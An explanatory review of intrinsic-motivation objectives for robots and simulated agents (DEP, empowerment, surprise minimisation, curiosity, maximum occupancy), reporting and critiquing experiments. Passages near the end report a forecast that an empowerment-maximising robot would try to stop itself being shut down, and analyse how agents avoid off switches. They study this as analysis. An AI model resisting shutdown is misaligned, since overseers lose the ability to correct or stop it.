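A regular oscillation can meet this condition. Suppose the readings of two sensors trace a circle, so that each later pair of readings is the earlier pair rotated by an angle θ. The velocities rotate in the same way, which makes the average proportional to a rotation by θ. The controller that DEP learns from this oscillation then commands the same rotation, and the movement sustains itself if κ is suitable. This works for any θ, so the rule allows many rhythms, and which one emerges depends on the body, the surroundings and the starting conditions. *DEP-RL* (2022) notes that, even in systems with few dimensions, small disturbances can determine which behaviour DEP settles into.

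### An arm with tendons

In *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* (2017), Der and Martius tried a slightly modified DEP rule on a robot arm with nine working artificial muscles. Each muscle is a motor that winds up a tendon attached to a spring. The controller sets the target length of every tendon 100 times a second. Each sensor reading combines a tendon's length with the compression of its spring.

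Engineers find such an arm hard to model. A slack tendon provides no information about the arm, so all the tendons have to stay tight. They pull against one another, and moving one changes the spring readings of the rest. Because of friction, reversing a series of commands doesn't return the arm to its starting pose. The shoulder can dislocate if the tendons become loose, but this never happened in the experiments.

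Der and Martius attached several objects to the arm and always started with the same controller, its connections all set to zero. They first hung a weight from the arm's tip. While the motors were off, the swinging weight left a tiny but regular trace in the spring readings. After the motors were turned on, the arm stayed mostly still, apart from occasional bursts of movement. After about 40 seconds, the timing between the measured forces and the motor commands became constant, and the weight moved in a steady circle.

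They then attached a half-filled bottle, horizontally in one experiment and vertically in another. In both cases the arm came to shake it roughly along its long axis. The controller's only information about the bottle's orientation was the force of the water hitting its walls.

The arm needed more help from the experimenters to turn a wheel. They fixed its tip to the crank of a weighted bar, but the joint was loose at first, so small movements of the arm had no definite effect on the bar. Once they tightened the joint, a single push started a rotation that continued by itself. They could also make the arm turn the bar the other way by applying a torque to the axle.

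The arm typically began to wipe, even without guidance, when it had a brush on its tip and a table about five centimetres above its resting position. The table damped vertical movement, so the strongest correlations developed along its surface. The timing between the muscles drifted slowly, although the wiping looked steady. In one trial, an experimenter imposed a different movement by hand for 11 seconds, and the arm continued it for only a few seconds after release.

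Der and Martius call this influence of the object "piloting". DEP strengthens correlations that persist for about the time τ. They set τ to one second, which is close to the time scale of the objects' own motion. They also gave the controller copies of its sensor readings from half a second earlier and reversed the sign of these copies in M. An oscillation with a period of one second reverses in half a second, so the copies should favour that rhythm. The experimenters therefore influenced the tempo of the motion, while the object mainly influenced its direction.

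With this explanation, someone who knew the settings could have predicted the behavioural mode, a rhythmic movement in the direction in which the object pushes back most regularly. For a bottle, that is along its axis. They could also predict that the arm won't discover static uses of an object, such as leaning on a wall, because the rule favours oscillations. But Der and Martius mostly describe individual runs and don't report how often each behaviour failed to appear, and they didn't try another learning rule on the same arm.

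They also suggest that the robot "may be said to recognize the object's identity". But resonance is enough to explain the different movements. The controller contains no categories of objects and would respond the same way to anything that produced the same forces as the bottle.

Like Stumpy, the arm stops when someone holds it, although its motors are strong enough to keep moving. When the joints are held still, the sensor readings stop changing, which is a resting state of the learning process. Both robots stop because of how they sense and learn, and this doesn't require any disposition to obey.

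### DEP and hardware since 2022

More recently, researchers have mainly used DEP to help simulated bodies explore during reinforcement learning, where a reward defines the task. *DEP-RL* combined DEP with a learned policy, and *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling simulated bodies that have muscles, includes DEP-RL as a baseline. Random noise sent separately to each muscle often tenses opposing muscles at once and stiffens the joints. DEP produces more coordinated movements, so the learner finds working gaits sooner. This is evidence that the movements are useful, but the reward shapes the final behaviour.

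*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) describes a real robot, shaped like a dung beetle, that runs a controller transferred from simulation. The controller uses a different Hebbian rule. The robot walked at about 12 centimetres per second on flat ground. It began walking when someone put it down, and its legs stopped oscillating when someone lifted it. An observer therefore can't identify a robot's learning rule just by seeing it stop when lifted.

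### What people see in a rolling robot

The tendon arm resists when a person first tries to move it in a regular pattern, and Der and Martius write that it "seems to have a will of its own". In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Marcus Scheunemann and colleagues measured such impressions in an experiment with 24 people, mostly university staff and students. The robot was a Sphero BB8, a toy version of the ball-shaped Star Wars robot, with a two-wheeled vehicle inside the ball.

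Each participant spent about five minutes with each of two behaviours, in a balanced order. In the adaptive condition, the robot continually updated its controller with the predictive information rule. In the baseline condition, it reacted to its sensors using a fixed controller that the same rule had shaped beforehand. The researchers asked participants to find out whether the two behaviours differed, and gave them a wand to nudge or block the robot. They didn't mention any task for the robot, because people might then have judged it by how well it did the task.

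After each session, the participants filled in two standard questionnaires. The table shows the estimated difference for each rating. A positive number means participants rated the adaptive robot higher.

| Rating | Scale | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1–7 | +0.83 | 0.007 |
| Competence | 1–7 | 0 | 0.988 |
| Discomfort | 1–7 | +0.25 | 0.287 |
| Human likeness | 1–5 | +0.90 | 0.002 |
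| Animacy | 1–5 | +0.83 | 0.002 |
| Likeability | 1–5 | +0.40 | 0.038 |
| Perceived intelligence | 1–5 | +0.10 | 0.715 |

Scheunemann and colleagues had predicted the higher warmth rating, and they consider the robot's continued adaptation its most likely cause. But the baseline robot used a balance controller and could only drive forwards, whereas the adaptive robot could also reverse and wobble. The researchers acknowledge that these movements might explain the difference in animacy. The movements could have affected warmth too. The estimated difference in competence was zero, but its 95 per cent confidence interval includes an advantage of 0.83 points for the adaptive robot, as large as the estimated difference in warmth.

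In an earlier pilot study, one side of the table had no barrier and the robot couldn't sense the edge. When it rolled towards participants, they judged it "suicidal" instead of thinking it was approaching them, and they rated it as less competent. For the main study, the researchers put a low foam wall around the whole table. The robot had no representation of the edge or of falling in either study, so it seemed suicidal because of a missing sensor and the shape of the table.

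An onlooker sees only the path a robot takes, which many different controllers could produce. A robot with a goal should find another way to reach it when circumstances change. Resuming a movement after an interruption isn't enough to show a goal. Stumpy's rotation in the wok also restarted after an interruption, but a round-bottomed pan makes rotation easy.

Another experiment with the tendon arm comes closer to such a test. Der and Martius gave the controller the position of the arm's tip in a camera image and let a regular movement develop. They then slowly rotated the camera by 90 degrees. The tip's path changed, whereas an arm with the goal of following a particular path would have adjusted its commands to keep to it. After a further 90 degrees the arm stopped, and a different movement began about 15 seconds later. The rule restored a regular relation between sensors and motors, but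 not the previous movement. An empowerment-driven agent might do better on a test like this, because it compares the states it could reach before it acts.

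## Empowerment in simulated worlds

The first empowerment experiments, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), mapped how much empowerment an agent would have at each place in two grid worlds, but no agent acted on the scores. Later experiments added a rule for choosing actions, so we can compare what we would expect from the scores with where the agents went and what they built.

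### A box, a beacon and a pole on a cart

One of the two worlds was a maze, and the other was an endless open floor with a single box. In five steps, an agent on open floor can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. The table shows the range of empowerment near the box, in bits.

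| Box | Agent senses the box and itself | Agent senses only itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Pushable | 5.93 to 7.79 | 5.93 everywhere |

A fixed box blocks a few paths and removes at most three of the 61 cells the agent can reach. A pushable box that the agent can sense raises the score, because each outcome combines the agent's position with the box's. The highest score corresponds to about 221 combinations, so an agent that moved toward higher scores would go to the box. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, the score is the same everywhere, as if the box weren't there. All of these results follow from counting outcomes, so someone could have predicted them without a simulation.

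In another experiment from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues changed the agent's body instead of its position. A beacon on an endless grid sent out a signal that weakened with distance. The agent had up to 20 detectors at fixed places around it and sensed which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment.

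Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, repeated this at every distance from 0 to 20 cells from the beacon. Up to 11 cells away, the best layouts were compact blobs, which roughly show the agent's position relative to the beacon. From 12 cells onwards they were arcs, which show only its direction. The layouts evolved far from the beacon were almost the same in every repetition, but those evolved close to it varied. This is probably because the best sensors at the beacon reached 4.32 bits, the most that 20 detectors can register, and many layouts can reach that limit. At 20 cells the best score was only 3.25 bits, so differences between layouts still mattered.

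The researchers also fixed the sensor and evolved the agent's repertoire of jumps. These repertoires varied even more between runs, although their empowerment was identical. Here a forecaster could calculate the empowerment that evolution would reach, but not which repertoire it would produce.

The 2008 paper also includes an agent that acts on its empowerment score. It could push a one-kilogram cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and its sensor showed the angle of a pole hinged on top. It looked ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. If the pole starts at rest and leans beyond a critical angle, it falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero.

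Among poles at rest, the upright one has the highest score. Poles that lean to one side while swinging quickly back have the highest score overall, by 0.07 bits, but the agent can't reach these states because none of its pushes lead into them. When Klyubin and colleagues ran the agent with a greedy rule, it kept the pole upright. Predicting this behavior therefore requires knowing which states the agent can reach and hold, as well as their scores.

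The same paper reports an experiment with a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, which tilted its head at random every two seconds. An infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, and someone occasionally put a book there. The researchers searched the recordings for a two-state memory that would give the robot the most empowerment. In cases where knowing about the book would have raised empowerment noticeably, the best memories usually raised it nearly as much. The robot's own data were enough to identify a feature of the world that affected its control, although the robot didn't use empowerment to choose its movements.

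### Balancing without a reward

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) used the greedy rule to control a simulated pendulum, bicycle and acrobot. An acrobot is a two-link robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at its hips. In the main experiments, the agent received the equations of motion, with some noise added, and no reward for balancing.

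The pendulum's motor had about half the torque needed to hold it out horizontally. Looking three actions ahead, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there for the rest of a 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also calculated the best strategy for an agent whose goal was to get the pendulum upright as fast as possible, and the two agents moved it in nearly the same way.

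The bicycle travelled at 10 kilometres per hour, and at each step the agent riding it could shift its weight slightly or turn the handlebar. If the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, it fell, and no later action had any effect. Jung and colleagues tried 143 combinations of initial lean and tipping speed. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starting conditions, and in many of the failures no rider could have prevented the fall.

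One failure came from the approximation of empowerment. The bicycle started upright but was already tipping at 20 degrees per second, and it recovered when tipping to one side but fell when tipping to the other. The two cases are mirror images, so an exact calculation would treat them alike. With more random samples in the estimate, the agent recovered from both.

The acrobot is weaker evidence that balancing emerges by itself. Its agent could only apply full torque in one direction or the other, which isn't enough to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a ready-made controller that balances the robot once it is very close to the handstand. The agent swung up and then used this controller to stay there. Empowerment accounts for both behaviors, but the designers supplied the skill of balancing.

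They also chose, for each system, the shortest horizon that produced "the desired effect". The results therefore show that a suitable horizon exists for each system. Someone who fixed the horizon before seeing any behaviour might have got a different result.

In these systems, the score changes smoothly, so an agent with a short horizon can tell which way to go. Jung and colleagues contrast this with a grid in which a taxi can pick up its passenger at only one cell. Three-step empowerment was higher at that cell and up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi a new way to affect the world. Further away, the passenger makes no difference to the score, so an agent with a short horizon would find the passenger only by accident.

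Jung and colleagues repeated only the pendulum experiment with a forward model that the agent had to learn. To encourage exploration, they moved an action's score closer to the highest possible empowerment the more uncertain its result was. The agent reached the upright position within about 250 steps and settled into its final behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received an explicit penalty for not being upright, took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states.

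RMAX eventually did somewhat better on that cost. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because the two agents learned different kinds of model. The empowerment agent's model generalized from one state to similar states, while RMAX had to visit each cell of its grid separately. This difference may explain much of the gap in speed.

### Three bodies in a world of blocks

Salge and colleagues put an agent in a world it could rebuild, inspired by the computer game Minecraft. Each location is empty or contains a block of earth or the agent. On each turn the agent can move in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block and climb one level at a time. The agent falls if there is nothing under it, but blocks stay where it puts them, even in mid-air.

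The agent looks 15 actions ahead. Its score counts only the positions where it could end up, so a block affects the score only if it helps or hinders the agent's movement. There are about 15 million billion sequences of 15 actions, far too many to check, so the program tries 1,000 random sequences from each state the agent could enter next and counts the different final positions. The agent then takes the action that leads to the state with the highest count.

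Salge and colleagues tested three bodies in a world three cells long, three wide and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. The standard body could climb, the second couldn't, and the third could fly. Each agent started in the middle of the surface and acted for 1,000 turns.

The non-climber usually stayed put and left the ground flat, because it could never get out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could dig down to, so it was preserving an option it would never use. The flyer dug down through the middle and destroyed the blocks, but often left the corners standing. The climber's behaviour varied most. It usually dug down first and then built the blocks into something like a staircase to the upper levels. In a typical run, its score rose until about turn 700 and then stayed at the top.

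The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each of the other bodies would have in the same place. The climber and the flyer each had the highest empowerment of the three bodies in their own finished worlds. The non-climber had low empowerment almost everywhere, and the other two bodies had more than it did even in the world it had kept flat.

Salge and colleagues conclude that someone could work out how the builder moves by looking at the blocks. Predicting the arrangement of blocks from the builder's body is harder. A forecaster could say in advance that a flyer will remove blocks, since they only get in its way, and that a non-climber won't dig itself in. For a climber, the forecaster could expect steps of some kind, but wouldn't know how many there will be or where.

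Even for the flyer, the amount of clearing depends on the approximation. Once the middle column is empty, a flyer halfway down it can reach all 72 locations within 15 actions, because it can remove any blocks in its way. An exact count would therefore give it the maximum score with all the outer blocks still in place, and it would have no reason to remove them. But the approximation uses random action sequences, which rarely contain the right combination of picking up, destroying and moving. Removing the blocks therefore raises the estimated score, so the agent keeps clearing.

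We can calculate how much the sampling leaves out. If a random sequence leads to position s with probability p(s), then m samples find on average

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))^m]

different positions. With 1,000 samples, the program is practically certain to find a position that one sequence in 50 reaches. It has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that a single sequence in 1,000 reaches, and a 1 per cent chance if the proportion is one in 100,000. The agent therefore responds mostly to places that are nearby or that it can reach in many ways, and its effective horizon is shorter than 15 actions. Salge and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent is less likely to lose access to a place with several routes. It is still a property of the estimate, which someone who knew only the definition of empowerment would miss.

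### Lava

Salge and colleagues added lava to two further worlds. Lava kills any agent next to it, which reduces the agent's empowerment to zero.

In the first world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the ground. The agent usually took a block from one cell back from the stream, placed it over the middle of the lava and crossed. Nearly all the runs began with such a bridge. At each turn the agent only compared the states it could enter next, although its behaviour looks planned. Picking up the block already raised the score, presumably because more of the agent's random action sequences then happened to build a bridge and cross. After the crossing, the runs diverged. The bridge had brought a large gain, but later holes and staircases brought small ones that sampling errors could easily outweigh.

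In the second world, lava started above ground in one corner and spread every five turns, with the agent in another corner. The agent survived in all of about 50 trials, although a true death rate of up to 6 per cent could also produce that result. It usually found one of three solutions:

- **Island:** The agent put a block down at the level of the lava and stepped onto it. This was the most common solution. Sometimes it then built bridges to other blocks, and sometimes it just stayed on its single block.
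- **Cave:** The agent dug a hole, covered it with a block and excavated tunnels underneath, leaving the ceiling intact.
- **Dam:** The agent added to blocks and holes that it had mostly made by accident, until they stopped the lava.

The world was deterministic and every run started from the same state, so the differences between runs came from randomness in how the agent evaluated and chose its actions. In the early turns, every action led to an estimated 55 to 65 reachable positions, and sampling errors often determined which action looked best. The blocks the agent happened to move in those turns affected which shelter it could make when the lava arrived. By then, fatal actions scored much lower than safe ones, so the randomness no longer mattered much.

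Survival was therefore predictable from the objective and the agent's accurate model, but the kind of shelter wasn't. Here too, the highest achievable score is a poor predictor of what the agent does. Relying on it would have meant predicting a cave every time, because agents in caves ended up with higher scores than agents on islands. But the agent never compared the finished shelters. Its score was very low when it first dropped into the hole, and rose only as it dug its tunnels.

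Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would also teach an agent to avoid it. But an agent with only that penalty would have no reason to dig tunnels or connect islands, so the designer would have to reward each behavior separately.

None of the block worlds had noise, and the sampling method doesn't work directly in worlds that do. Where chance can push the agent into the lava, whether it crosses might depend on how it calculates empowerment, as on the windy bridge that Tiomkin, Salge and Polani described in 2025.

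### Learned estimates

A neural network can estimate empowerment where counting or sampling outcomes is impractical. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, mention work from 2015 in which a network learned from past experience to act as if it were maximising empowerment, without an explicit forward model.

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict the next sensor reading, one from the current reading alone and the other from the current reading and the agent's action. The intrinsic reward was the first network's error minus the second's, so it was higher where knowing the action improved the prediction. This reward is only loosely related to empowerment. It depends on the actions the agent actually takes, and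 under several assumptions about the networks, increasing it raises a lower bound on one-step empowerment.

They added this reward to the task reward in three grid worlds where the task gave no reward until the agent reached its goal. For comparison, they trained one agent with a standard learning algorithm and no intrinsic reward, and a second, "curious" agent that was rewarded for sensor readings its network couldn't yet compress well. The table gives the average number of frames, in millions, before each agent first succeeded consistently. Each average covers ten runs, and a run that never reached consistent success counted as 10 million frames.

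| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Both intrinsic rewards helped a great deal in the three-room task, where the curious agent was fastest. In the second task, the differences weren't statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent beat the standard algorithm with a p-value of 0.041, but Massari and colleagues used a one-sided test and chose its direction after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. So the intrinsic rewards clearly improved on the standard algorithm in only one of the three tasks. Since these agents also had a task reward, the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without one.

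### Is the motivation the agent's own?

The block-world agent had no task, but its designers still chose the quantity it maximised. In 2009, before the block-world experiments, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued against this kind of design in general. If someone outside supplies an agent's values, they said, the things it responds to matter to the designer and not to the agent. A living thing, by contrast, must constantly act to stay in existence, so what happens matters to it. Their approach, enactive AI, therefore requires a system to generate and maintain its own identity, and to regulate its interactions with the world according to whether they threaten that identity.

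Guckelsberger and Salge reply that empowerment is "sufficiently intrinsic" to meet the enactive requirements. An agent can calculate it from its own sensors and actions, without anyone assigning a meaning to either. They also argue that maintaining empowerment is self-referential, because an agent that keeps some control over the world thereby keeps its ability to maintain that control. Since empowerment falls as the agent's options shrink, the agent can respond to a threat before it becomes fatal.

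They concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself give an agent a precarious existence. The designer has to build that in, or it has to arise from the agent's dependence on its surroundings. The block-world agent is a weak example of precariousness because it doesn't need energy or repairs, and it can die only because the simulation's rules disable its moves near lava. Salge and his colleagues also decided that its score would count positions and how far ahead it would look, so the agent works out for itself which blocks are useful, but by a standard they set. If Froese and Ziemke require the standard of value itself to arise from the agent, this agent doesn't meet their requirement.

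Whether we call the agent's motivation its own doesn't affect the forecasts, since the agent will take the same actions either way. Guckelsberger and Salge forecast that a robot maintaining its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They reason that a robot that is switched off can do nothing to regain control, even with a full battery. They didn't test this in an experiment. As with the off switch on the grid, the robot's model would have to include the shutdown, and the shutdown would have to fall within the robot's horizon. The robot would also need some action that could prevent it.

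### Survival and control with nobody else present

The agents in these experiments avoided lava and kept bicycles upright without any penalty for dying or falling. Their models represented death and falling as states in which actions no longer make any difference. This is accurate for many real dangers, but it means the agents were protecting their influence and stayed alive only because they would have none if they died. If such an agent had already lost its influence, it would have no reason to stay alive, just as the grid agent that sensed only its column had no reason to avoid an off cell in a north–south corridor.

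The agents also changed their surroundings only as far as this increased their scores. In the small block world, the climber stopped building once it had finished its staircase. But that world had only 72 locations to reach, and the agent could carry only one block, so it had no way to accumulate anything. We can't conclude that such an agent would stop in a larger world, where something nearby might always increase its options.

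The block-world score included only position, so the agents used blocks to improve their mobility. Salge and colleagues suggest that agents that could also sense the blocks around them might have reasons to build more varied structures.

These agents also had no reason to preserve anything that only another kind of agent could use. The flyer, for example, destroyed blocks that a climber would have needed for a staircase.

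## What happens when the objective is changed

Predictive information is high only when an agent's sensor readings are both varied and predictable. Rewarding only variety or only predictability leads to different behavior. Suppose a robot has a single light sensor, which it can point at a blank wall, a lamp that alternates between on and off at each time step, or a television showing random static. The table gives three quantities, in bits, for each target after the robot has watched it long enough to learn any pattern.

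| Quantity | Wall | Lamp | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the reading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the next reading, given the last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictive information | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises predictive information will watch the lamp. If it maximises entropy alone, its objective doesn't favour the lamp over the static. If it minimises entropy, it will face the wall. If it seeks what it can't predict, it will keep watching the static.

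The learning rule of Martius and colleagues leaves out the term for unpredictability, so it might not lead a robot to choose the lamp over the static either.

### Variety without predictability

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to maximise entropy in two simple video games. Its reward at each step was the surprise of the current picture, −ln p(s). The program estimated p(s) from how often each kind of object had occupied each square so far in the episode.

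In one game, a maze, only the agent moved, so the picture could change only if it did. The agent explored thoroughly and found the goal. In the other game, the agent could catch butterflies that flew about at random. Under the same objective, it learned to avoid them, because the random flight of free butterflies keeps the picture changing.

### The dark room

An agent that minimises surprise could seemingly just find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, but most animals don't live this way. Critics raised this dark-room problem against Karl Friston's free energy principle, which says that living things act to keep their long-run average surprise low.

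*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) restates the reply that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world, including expectations it inherited or learned. An animal that expects to be fed and to see things will find starving in the dark very surprising, even if its sensor readings are constant.

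They write the value of a plan π as the sum of two terms:

value(π) = H(outcomes under π) + Σ p(s|π) ln p(s|m)

The entropy term favours plans with varied outcomes, and the other term favours outcomes likely under the agent's model m. Suppose the model gives a lit room a probability of 0.9 and a dark room 0.1. A plan that always leads to the dark room has a value of ln 0.1, or −2.30, and one that always leads to the lit room has a value of −0.11. The best plan leads to the lit room nine times in ten and has a value of zero. If we swap the two probabilities, the agent will spend most of its time in the dark room.

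The reply therefore answers the objection, but it makes the formula much less useful for forecasting. Whether an agent stays in a dark room now depends on the expectations in its model, which a forecaster has to find out separately. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, which defends the reply, accepts that what an agent minimises has to be assessed case by case, because models differ across species and individuals.

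### Minimising surprise in calm and unstable worlds

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested an agent with almost no built-in expectations. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agent's reward is the log-probability of its new state, given the states it has already visited in the same episode:

r(t) = ln p(s(t)), with p estimated from s(1), …, s(t−1)

If a light has been off in nine of the last ten steps, the agent receives a reward of −0.11 for seeing it off and −2.30 for seeing it on. The agent also receives the current estimate of p as an input, so it can learn to take actions that make later states more familiar. For example, it might accept some surprise while building a shelter because the shelter will make the weather less surprising later.

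Berseth and colleagues predicted that such an agent would be active in an unstable world, where the state keeps changing even if the agent does nothing useful, and passive in a calm one. Their experiments support the first prediction. In Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and the agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows or surviving. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) shows why: as an episode goes on, the agent's estimate comes to favour blocks in the bottom row only, so a growing pile is surprising. In the shooting game Doom, the agent dodged fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff braced itself against the ground and stopped at the edge.

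Hugessen and colleagues confirmed the other half of the forecast. Their surprise-minimising agent stood still in a maze, but in an environment with butterflies it caught them, because an empty field is easier to predict.

To measure how unstable a world is, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy produced by a random player, a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser's entropy was 11.9 below the random player's, while the novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it. In the calmer Atari game Berzerk, the corresponding differences were 2.9 and 17.2. The comparison explains where each objective can have a large effect, but it requires training both agents first, so it doesn't predict their behaviour from the rules of the game. In River Raid, contrary to what the objectives' names suggest, the surprise minimiser had higher entropy than the random player and the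 novelty seeker had lower.

An agent may also fail to find the behaviour that its objective favours. In the game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it finds its way through randomly placed doors to a safe room. Reaching the room means more surprise early on but much less later. The SMiRL agent didn't explore enough to get there until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

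The researchers also changed the Tetris agent's behaviour without changing its reward formula. When they started its record of past states with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble one. This supports the reply to the dark-room problem, since the agent acted on the expectations it was given, and it shows how strongly those expectations can affect what an agent does.

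Hugessen and colleagues then let a program choose, before each episode, whether to reward the agent for raising surprise or for lowering it. The program learned to prefer whichever choice moved the entropy further from a random player's:

score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

In a large field with very many butterflies, a random player catches a lot of them by accident, so the agent could make a bigger difference by avoiding them, and it learned to do so. With very few butterflies, it learned to catch nearly all of them. At intermediate densities, it switched back and forth between the two. A forecaster who knew the formula and the rules of the game, but not the number of butterflies, couldn't have predicted whether the agent would catch them or avoid them.

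### Curiosity and unlearnable noise

Many researchers use prediction error itself as a reward, usually in addition to a task reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain why with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to perform long sequences of correct actions before scoring anything. An agent that explores at random almost never scores and so has nothing to learn from. A "curious" agent gets a reward wherever its forward model fails:

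r(t) = |s(t+1) − φ(s(t), a(t))|²

We would expect the agent to go somewhere unfamiliar, stay until its model has improved, and then move on. But if the readings there are random, the model never improves and the agent never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In the earlier example, if "light" is 1 and "dark" is 0, the best guess about the static is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every step.

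Berseth and colleagues ran two novelty-seeking agents of this general kind in their unstable worlds. In Tetris, the agents made an increasing variety of block patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as they learned. The humanoids jumped off the cliff and rolled around on a treadmill, falling in many different ways. Like pure static, these worlds offer an endless supply of new situations to an agent that doesn't try to control them.

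A remedy is to reward learning progress, the decrease in prediction error, instead of the error itself. A robot watching the blinking lamp starts with an error of about 0.25 and reduces it to zero, so it is rewarded while it learns. The static gives it no reward because the error stays the same. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes a related distinction between surprisal, which is high whenever an outcome is improbable, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It also uses the example of a television showing static, where each frame is improbable but after a while no longer changes the observer's beliefs.

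Berseth and colleagues credit learning-progress methods with avoiding noisy distractions. In the long run, an agent driven by learning progress should move from one learnable thing to the next and lose its motivation once nothing is left to learn, whereas a curious agent near a source of noise will always have a reason to stay. In practice, the progress-driven agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of errors, so a lucky run of guesses could make noise look learnable for a time.

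### Causal entropic forces

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), proposed a physical version of keeping one's options open. A system in state x could follow many different paths over the next τ seconds. Its causal path entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over them:

S(x) = −Σ p(path|x) ln p(path|x)

A causal entropic force pushes a system in the direction in which the entropy of its possible future paths, S(x), increases fastest. The force is F = T∇S(x), where T sets its strength. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the idea to groups of animals and compares it to the physics of gases, in which every detailed arrangement of the particles is equally probable. If four future paths are equally probable, and three begin with a left turn and one with a right turn, an agent should turn left three times in four.

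In the best-known demonstration, the force moves a cart so that the pole hinged on top stays upright. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an upright pole leaves the most choices for later actions. Other demonstrations include a particle in a box, a puzzle that resembles tool use by animals, and a task that two discs solve by cooperating.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the definition can't account for these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step. If random disturbances are the same size everywhere, each step adds the same amount, so S(x) is the same for every state and the force is zero. An upright pole amplifies disturbances, which spreads out its possible final positions but doesn't change the entropy of the whole path. Walls can make the entropy depend on position, and Kappen thought this might explain the tool and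 cooperation tasks, but not the particle in a box or the balanced pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

If Kappen is right, the simulations depended on a detail missing from the published principle, and someone calculating the force from the definition would have predicted no balancing. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because it measures only the differences that the agent's own actions make, compared with noise in its observations.

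### Occupying as many futures as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, also start from the entropy of future paths, but they treat the agent's choices separately from the randomness of the world. Their maximum occupancy principle tells an agent to maximise

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)]

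H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the uncertainty about what that action will lead to. The weights α and β set the importance of each term, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so only the variety of actions counts.

In an open space with the same actions available everywhere, every state has the same value, for the reason Kappen gave, so the agent walks at random. Purposeful behaviour appears when fewer actions are available in some states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues represent death as a state that permanently allows only one action and has a value of zero.

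The "survival instinct" that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe depends on γ, the weight the agent gives to the future. When α = 1, β = 0 and actions are deterministic, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. On an endless floor with five actions, V = ln 5/(1 − γ). Suppose four of the moves from some cell lead to such a floor and the fifth turns the agent off permanently. The agent chooses the fifth move about once in 7.8 million visits to that cell when γ is 0.9, and once in 21 when γ is 0.5.

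With γ at 0.9, the agent would also usually avoid the delayed off switch that the two-step empowerment agent ignored, stepping on it about once in 500,000 visits.

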